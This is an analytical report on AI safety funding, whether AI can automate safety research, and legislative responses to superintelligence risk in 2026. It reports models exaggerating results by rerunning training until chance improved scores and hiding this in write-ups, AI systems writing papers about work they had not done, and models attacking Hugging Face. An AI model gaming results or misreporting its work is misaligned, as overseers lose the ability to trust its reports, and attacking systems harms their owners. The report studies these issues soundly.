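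The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier statement of the same outlook, describes a sepsis-prediction tool made by the software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Fields where mistakes are dangerous tend to adopt AI slowly because of failures like this, and the delay gives people time to find faults.

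This is less reassuring if the danger starts inside a frontier lab, where the caution of hospitals and other customers has no effect. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so no customer's caution could have prevented the attack.

Kapoor and colleagues make their claim about neglect in an announcement of their new nonprofit, STABL, which will work on institutional change and resilience. The claim may well be true, but counting safety papers and staff can't settle it, because much work on resilience, such as securing a power grid, has nothing to do with AI and wouldn't be counted.

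Bengio and colleagues include resilience among the research their third would fund, so the two groups partly agree, but they disagree about what should come first. Bengio and colleagues expect advanced AI to get around defences, which means defenders will need powerful AI of their own, and they can't rely on it until it is safe and aligned. Resilience is also most useful against harms short of extinction, since it helps people recover. It could still help prevent a loss of control, for example by making it harder for an escaped system to break into other computers.

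### Whether the subject crowds out present harms

Another objection is that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper by Hoes and Gilardi, reports three online experiments that tested this by showing more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK different accounts of the risks from AI. Accounts of existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

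Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post that welcomed the result, complained that she had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" in announcing it. If anything, her apparent skepticism about existential risk makes the finding more convincing.

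The experiments measured what individuals worry about. People can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a research council has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against the idea that individuals get distracted, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

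Whether safety funding takes money away from work on present harms depends on the funder and the research. If a government has a fixed budget for AI research, a new programme on loss of control could leave less money for one on discrimination. A philanthropist who cares mainly about extinction would probably never have funded research on discrimination. Some research could also help with both safety and present harms, such as a better method for finding out why a model made a decision. Bengio and colleagues make this argument, writing that the choice "is not a question of either/or".

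The public may not be easy to distract. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, while concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who want governments to act on superintelligence might therefore do better to talk about present harms as well, although any resulting law might cover only those harms.

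### Whether the field could use more money well

Even if more safety work is worthwhile, more money may not produce much of it quickly. An estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. If they handled all of the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expected to give in 2026, each would be responsible for roughly $31–62 million. While recruiting in May, Coefficient Giving said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

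A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. They could name five organisations that could put an extra $10 million to good use, and their own fund gave away millions after a month or two of investigation. Coefficient Giving replied that some organisations want money from other funders, some are waiting for their applications to be reviewed, and others could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet its standard. It also said its staff spend much of their time creating organisations, which means spotting a gap, planning a project to fill it and persuading someone suitable to run it.

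Coefficient Giving agrees that some of these organisations would do good with a larger grant, but it thinks the same money could do more good elsewhere or later. "No room for more money" therefore doesn't have to mean that extra money would be wasted. For the neglect argument to hold, the grant only has to be worth more than it costs. A funder with a limited budget is right to be choosier than that, but a government comparing safety research with its other spending might reasonably fund projects that Coefficient Giving turned down.

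The shortage could become much worse. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models what would happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders could turn much of their wealth into cash in 2028. In the main scenario, $6.84 billion a year becomes available for AI safety, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well. About $20 billion builds up unspent by the end of 2032, and the field can't use the full annual amount until 2033.

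The model is a scenario, as its creator stresses, and its estimate of capacity may be too low. Philanthropists already expected to give twice $0.92 billion in 2026, though that total includes multi-year grants and a broader range of work. Grantmaking teams can also grow quickly. Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled.

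Experienced researchers take longer to train. The field is already short of people who can supervise juniors, and more funding can't give a new researcher ten years of experience. It can pay experienced people to move from other fields, and it can pay for compute, which doesn't require more supervisors. Frontier labs have an advantage because they already employ the people they need. A charity would need years to recruit as many technical staff as Anthropic moved to safety work in November 2026.

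The shortages mean that an extra experienced researcher or manager is currently worth more than an extra grant of the same cost, not that the field is large enough. Funders would therefore probably do best to spend part of any new money on training supervisors and starting organisations.

### Whether a few thousand people are enough

The analyst who counted 1,100 people in AI safety in 2025 doubted that the field needs to be huge. The number of people needed to solve a problem varies widely, from Newton working out the law of gravitation alone to the roughly 400,000 people needed for the Apollo programme. After looking at several other projects that seemed more like AI safety, the analyst concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

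The examples are weak evidence because the staffing figures came from ChatGPT and all the projects had succeeded. A fair test would also include problems that a few thousand capable people worked on for decades without solving. Someone else made the opposite comparison, noting that Britain had 690,900 green jobs in 2023 and that renewable energy employed 16.2 million people worldwide. Those figures don't help much either, because many of those people install solar panels or run power stations, work that has no equivalent in AI safety.

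Another commenter thought that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be much worse than having too many. A field twice as large as necessary would waste part of some clever people's careers, while one half as large as necessary might not solve the problem before superintelligence arrives. This argument supports adding people, at least while the field is small, but it doesn't establish how many are needed. Speed also matters, since a few thousand people might need thirty years to solve alignment and have only five.

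### Whether AI could do the research

If AI systems could do safety research, the shortage of people would matter much less. By late 2026 they were doing a good deal of the routine work in AI research generally. In November, OpenAI reported a rise in its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The rate went from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Part of that rise may reflect changes in which tasks the researchers chose to delegate. The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of assignments to write code for running models.

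People still came up with most of the ideas. Some researchers on the first stage of training OpenAI's newest model said they had developed ideas in conversation with its coding assistant, while OpenAI's safety monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep this advantage for long.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent something new by itself. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. The target was a method human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or could use the internet.

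On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. Its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this and excluding gains that broke the task's rules. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training but still couldn't match it, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too.

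Both original models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, although their transcripts show they knew this was misleading. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

This was one task with a budget of a few thousand dollars, and the agents had to work without human help. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast and models a year earlier would have done far worse. The test is therefore weak evidence about what AI will be able to invent in 2028. The test also concerned capability research, and plenty of safety work needs no new invention. For example, an agent that looks for ways to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice can show the tricks that worked.

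The exaggeration is more worrying for safety than the lack of invention. Epoch AI's researchers could catch it because the task had a score and they could check how each model had obtained it. If a lab asked an agent to find out whether another model was hiding its goals, and the agent reported that it found nothing, somebody would have to repeat much of the investigation to know whether it had looked properly. A misaligned agent might also have a reason to mislead the lab. AI may therefore speed up work on jailbreaks and software flaws much sooner than work on loss of control, where wrong answers are hardest to spot.

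AI systems commonly write misleading reports in other sciences too. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems each tackled 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 papers failed a research integrity check, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 papers free of violations. But it also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

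AI that could do research reliably would speed up both safety and capability research. If both became ten times faster, safety researchers would get ten times as much done in a year, but more powerful models would also arrive much sooner. It would help if AI sped up safety research more than capability research, or if a lab gave safety a larger share of its AI labour. In Anthropic's compute figures, safety has a modestly larger share of AI-driven research (12%) than of all research (6%).

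Waiting for AI systems that are better at research is also risky. In Gan's model, a lab should usually do a larger share of its safety work early, because what it learns protects it from then on. The exception is when safety research becomes more productive very quickly, as people who expect AI to solve alignment are counting on. If they are right, some of today's research will look slow and expensive in a few years, but if they are wrong, a lab that waited will have only the methods people have already developed and will find it hard to make up the lost years.

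## How much attention governments have paid

Before 2023, governments rarely discussed superintelligence except to set it aside. By December 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban it, and members of Congress had drafted three detailed plans for regulating the most advanced AI. None of these had become law. Government attention has grown greatly, but it still consists mostly of statements and proposals.

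### Mentions, hearings, bills and laws

A minister can mention superintelligence in a speech with almost no effort and do nothing more about it. A hearing takes more work, because a committee has to set aside a morning, find witnesses and question them. Writing a bill means deciding exactly what to forbid or require, and passing it takes a majority. But a bill is weaker evidence of government attention than it looks, since a single member can introduce one that hardly anybody else supports.

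The best-known counts of government attention cover AI in general. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023 and about nine times as many as in 2016. US states passed 131 laws related to AI in 2024, up from one in 2016. Many of these laws deal with matters such as deepfakes, so both totals could keep rising even if legislators never discussed loss of control.

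Searching for "superintelligence" would be more precise, but in the US it may soon stop working. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump announced in September 2026 that government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. If officials do this, the search will also return documents about ordinary AI, such as a memo about software for processing tax returns.

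A few laws address loss of control without banning anything. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and its preamble lists problems of control among those risks. A California law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. These laws are the strongest action legislators have taken on the subject so far, and neither depends on a belief that superintelligence is near.

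### From 2016 to 2025

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Obama White House in October 2016, considered superintelligence and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the milder ones already visible, such as security and privacy problems, and to fund research on the rest. No AI system could hold a conversation at the time, so this position was defensible.

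ChatGPT led governments to pay more attention. In 2023 Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers worried about loss of control, testified to a Senate subcommittee. That November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A month later the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a private forum for senators on "doomsday scenarios".

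In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023), a sceptical witness at that forum, compared the fear of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But she also told the senators that they had no way of knowing which experts were right about AGI. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would watch for signs of AGI and prepare a plan in case somebody built it. Congress did not set up the institute, and the Senate's forums led to a road map but no law on advanced AI.

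Governments' interest then shifted towards competition. At the next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The US and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration. In 2025, the US government probably gave a great deal of attention to AI but less to its dangers.

Yet that summer a few members of Congress began to talk about superintelligence directly. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the danger, collects their statements. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, said she would not vote for "the development of skynet" (the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films).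 Greene was objecting to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, so her remark was partly about states' rights. The page's compilers chose statements that supported their argument, and the list doesn't show how many members had said nothing.

Britain followed a similar path slightly later. When asked in autumn 2025 what powers it was considering over superintelligent AI, the government replied that the possibility of such AI "must be taken seriously" and pointed to existing rules (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker urged ministers to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat and to prevent anyone from building it in the UK (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

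### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on the first stage of training models. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the post drew more than 125 million views.

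Coxon's claims were more limited than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to win would do later. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN current models posed no risk of extinction. He was also reporting what colleagues believed, which outsiders normally cannot check, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

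Congress reacted within a day, despite being on summer recess. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, describes dozens of lawmakers with new proposals. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on a daytime talk show, "This is scary stuff." Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked for a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, wanted a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's models.

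Not everyone trusted Coxon. Cruz and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about extinction. Coxon said the decision was his own, and he gave up his unvested shares by leaving after four months. A senior House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "I think he's wrong." The same member supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn the subject in depth when a committee could do it.

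### The bills to ban superintelligence

The two boldest proposals predate the panic over Coxon. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced theirs in early September, several days before Coxon resigned, and formally introduced it on 23 and 24 September. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill on the day Coxon resigned, so he must have planned it beforehand. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill's text.

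The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that advanced AI generally means any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department's head would revise each year. During the pause, companies could not train or modify such systems, or release new ones. Individuals who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

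GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023, so the pause would stop almost all work on frontier models. The ban could also apply to AI that isn't superintelligent. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests, so the law's scope might depend on how a department that doesn't yet exist interprets "deceive".

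The British bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. The definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities. This avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence, but nobody can safely test whether a system can overpower a government, and a ban that applied only after somebody had built such a system would come too late. The bill therefore also lets ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources from which someone could build superintelligence.

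Some AI company employees supported the American ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also gave the bill little chance of passing. Even some allies had reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but wanted "a more measured approach".

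In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories make up about one in twenty members of the two houses. A larger group of over 125, which Sobel says he has joined, recognises superintelligence as a national security threat and backs binding rules on the most powerful AI, a weaker commitment than a ban.

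Private members' bills rarely become law, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that members mainly use them to raise awareness and pressure ministers. By that standard, Sobel had some success. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found the government open to narrower measures on national security risks. But ministers also rejected a proposed "kill switch", a power to turn off AI models in an emergency.

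### The labs ask for a slowdown

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies also called for government action, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, stresses that they did not ask for a pause. They wanted governments to have the option of one, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

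Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, with an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that their labs rarely agree on anything. Some lawmakers were unimpressed. Khanna said in a video that the essay "doesn't go nearly far enough", asked Amodei for his own estimate of the chance of doom, and called for a ban on self-improving AI (ANI, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

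On 30 November Amodei set out what a law might contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main parts:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside the labs, with access like an employee's
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
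- safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further

Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Casar replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

Sacks attacked the November plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies get rules written to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, traces the charge to October 2025 and says that in August 2026 Sacks compared pre-release testing to queuing at the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences. In May 2025 he described AI growing beyond human control as a legitimate worry, but thought companies had exaggerated it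 far beyond the evidence.

Anthropic could profit from costly rules, because it can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't. In October Sacks made a more specific version of this point about a bill Anthropic had drafted, which also used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He argued, in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that a fixed threshold will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley as computing gets cheaper. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but it has much less force against one that officials revise every year, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

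The rest of the plan is harder to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture by Anthropic. A compulsory wait before using a new model to build the next one would hurt the leading labs most, because they are the ones with such models. A company can also have a selfish reason to warn about a real danger. Sacks's argument is a good reason for legislators to get their drafts from someone other than Anthropic, but it doesn't show how likely a loss of control is.

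### Why Congress passed nothing

When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four working days before members went home to campaign for the November elections. Its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating AI as urgent. The only AI-related bill that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to a vote that week was about data centres.

Johnson also opposed emergency legislation, telling CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he wanted members to sit down with AI executives instead. His argument has some force against a pause that binds only American companies, but much less against requiring labs to report accidents or keep a working off switch, since neither would slow them down much. It also depends on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence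 first will control it, which Coxon and Hubinger doubted.

To find out whether China would slow down too, Khanna asked three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, to join American labs in pacing development. None replied by his deadline of 22 September. After a congressional hearing the next day on a possible US–China agreement, he wrote to them again. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that his questions included whether they were working on self-improving AI, whether they were developing kill switches and whether they would allow independent inspections. He wrote that neither the US nor China "wins if humans lose control of this technology."

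He also asked the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to assess both America's ability to respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system and how well China's leaders understand the catastrophic risks. These were unusually good requests, because the assessments would provide information that speeches and bills don't. The companies' silence is less informative, since a Chinese firm has little to gain from answering a hostile American politician.

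Supporters of new rules also disagreed with each other. Sanders wanted a ban and a pause, while other Democrats wanted safety reviews or compulsory reporting. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, backed a bill on catastrophic risks, but it centred on AI that helps people cause nuclear or biological disasters, and they had published no text by mid-September. AI also falls under several committees. Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee in the Senate, and Ted Lieu suggested one in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against the idea by November to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

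The elections removed one obstacle to a strong law by giving Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains why passing one will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin expects more from narrower measures with support in both parties, such as whistleblower protections, or from provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass.

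Meanwhile, the proposals became more specific. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists them with the earlier bills.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
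| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until new rules exist | In committee in both chambers |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Ban on superintelligence, and controls on its precursors | No government support |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Power for the homeland security secretary to order AI products slowed, suspended or shut down | Introduced in the House with sponsors from both parties |
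| SAFE AI Act (US) | Government testers inside labs, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Introduced by a Democratic senator |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Testing by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Revised by its Democratic sponsor, without formal Republican backing |

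The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the concern about an intelligence explosion. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress approved it in January 2027, those provisions would not apply until the middle of 2028.

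### What President Trump has said

As a candidate in 2024, Trump said on a podcast that AI was powerful and needed watching, and that "there are people that say it takes over the human race". He was more dismissive in office. On 14 September 2026, with Congress in uproar, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). He posted the same day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

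At the UN General Assembly on 22 September he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He may have meant only that he would encourage AI, not that he would build what Sanders wanted to ban, because in the same speech he announced "superintelligence" as the new name for AI in general. Common Dreams thought he was unaware that the term has a specific meaning in the field.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns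 against robust regulations...*, 2026).

The president's view of the danger changed considerably in two months, from a hoax to something that needs managing, but he still opposed binding rules almost as strongly. His speeches are also a poor guide to how much attention his administration gives the danger. In June, three months before the "hoax" remark, the Commerce Department used national security powers to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, as Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) recounts. By 4 December, the Super Intelligence Force had also given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

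### China, the United Nations and the Paris Call

China has included loss of control in official documents. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued by a national standards committee in 2024, lists the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. This description is close to the argument from instrumental convergence, and it was blunter than what most Western governments had said at the time. However, the framework is guidance rather than law.

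In public, Chinese officials combine reassurance with complaints about Western alarm. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. It also reports that President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai he believed AI would always remain under human control. Xi's statement could be a commitment to keep AI under control or a denial that there is much to worry about. Khanna requested an intelligence assessment to find out the thinking behind such statements.

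On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot make any country meet that deadline, and two months earlier Trump had told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

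A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It included six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promises are slightly firmer than the declaration signed at Bletchley three years earlier, which contained no obligations but had the support of the two most important governments, the US and China.

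### Whether attention follows evidence, incidents or publicity

Research findings on their own seem to have influenced few politicians. The AI Impacts survey, with its median of 5%, had been public since January 2024, and the main arguments were much older. Coxon's post contained no new data, but Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Wall Street Journal report, said the post was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Researchers had been testifying since 2023, so if Silverman is right, most politicians had missed that testimony.

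Incidents did more to draw attention. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in late July, and the employees' letter followed about a week later. When Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, his office cited that attack and similar episodes at Anthropic and Meta, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. But the rush in Congress came only on 9 September, about seven weeks after the disclosure and one day after Coxon's post. The August recess explains part of the delay, though members responded to Coxon while still away.

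The order of events suggests that publicity and incidents affected different people. Sanders, Casar and Sobel already took the danger seriously, and the incidents gave them a reason to act. Coxon's post reached dozens of members who had shown little interest before. The approaching election must also have encouraged members to comment on a subject that a hundred million people had just read about. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, although voters angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer.

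The same thing happened on a smaller scale in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, which was striking evidence of what AI could do. A few days later, Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari renewed their calls for a pause and a ban, according to Common Dreams. They were responding to a post by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who said that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it.

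Attention that depends on the messenger's credibility is easy to undermine. Cruz and Sacks could question Coxon's motives, but nobody could dismiss the attack on Hugging Face that way, because OpenAI had admitted it. Some of the new attention was less fragile. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate serious AI failures and brief Congress on them. The bills of early December, three months after Coxon's post, include clauses on automated AI research that required careful thought to draft.

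## What surveys show about policymakers' understanding

Nobody seems to have tested what policymakers know about superintelligence risk. Pollsters have asked officials how well informed they feel, what they expect from AI and which rules they want, but their answers are only indirect evidence of understanding. In the most relevant survey so far, 111 American national security practitioners and experts expected AGI soon and thought a loss of control quite possible. However, most of them work on AI risks for a living, so their answers are weak evidence of what an ordinary legislator knows.

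### Four parts of understanding

An official can understand one aspect of the risk and be lost on another. Four things are worth testing separately:

- awareness, which means having heard that people might lose control of advanced AI
- grasp of the argument, which means being able to explain why that might happen and what critics dispute
- a considered estimate, which means a view of how likely it is that the person can give reasons for
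- independent judgement, which means being able to assess a claim about AI without relying on whoever made it

Awareness of superintelligence risk is easy to test, but it is weak evidence of understanding, because anyone who has seen a *Terminator* film has heard of machines escaping human control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts from many countries wrote for governments, offers a reasonable standard for judging whether policymakers understand the argument. It says that misaligned goals make a loss of control more likely, and that experts disagree about the odds because they have different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will use it. An official who could explain this would meet the standard, whether or not they found the argument convincing.

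Giving a number doesn't show that an official has thought about the question. An official who says 5% may be repeating a figure from a newspaper, while one who says only "close to zero" may have thought about it for years. One sign of a considered estimate is that it is consistent with the person's other answers.

Independent judgement is the hardest to test and probably the most useful in government. Suppose a lab tells a committee that its new model passed every safety test. A member with good judgement would notice that the lab hadn't said who chose the tests or whether the model could tell it was being tested, and she would want to know both. She wouldn't need to be able to run the tests herself.

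Field's survey of AI experts is a good model for part of a survey of policymakers, because it asked about separate steps of the argument for superintelligence risk and about familiarity with the ideas behind them. Nobody seems to have asked legislators similar questions.

### A survey of national security practitioners

Little research exists on what security officials think about AGI and superintelligence, according to *AI Risk Barometer*, a project page of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST ran a survey to fill part of this gap, and *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to everyone who finished. The survey had more than 70 questions. Of the 111 people who completed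 it, 16 answered in an interview and the rest online.

In this group, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped design the survey, and two of the report's four authors work there. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, paid for the survey. In October 2025, that nonprofit published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

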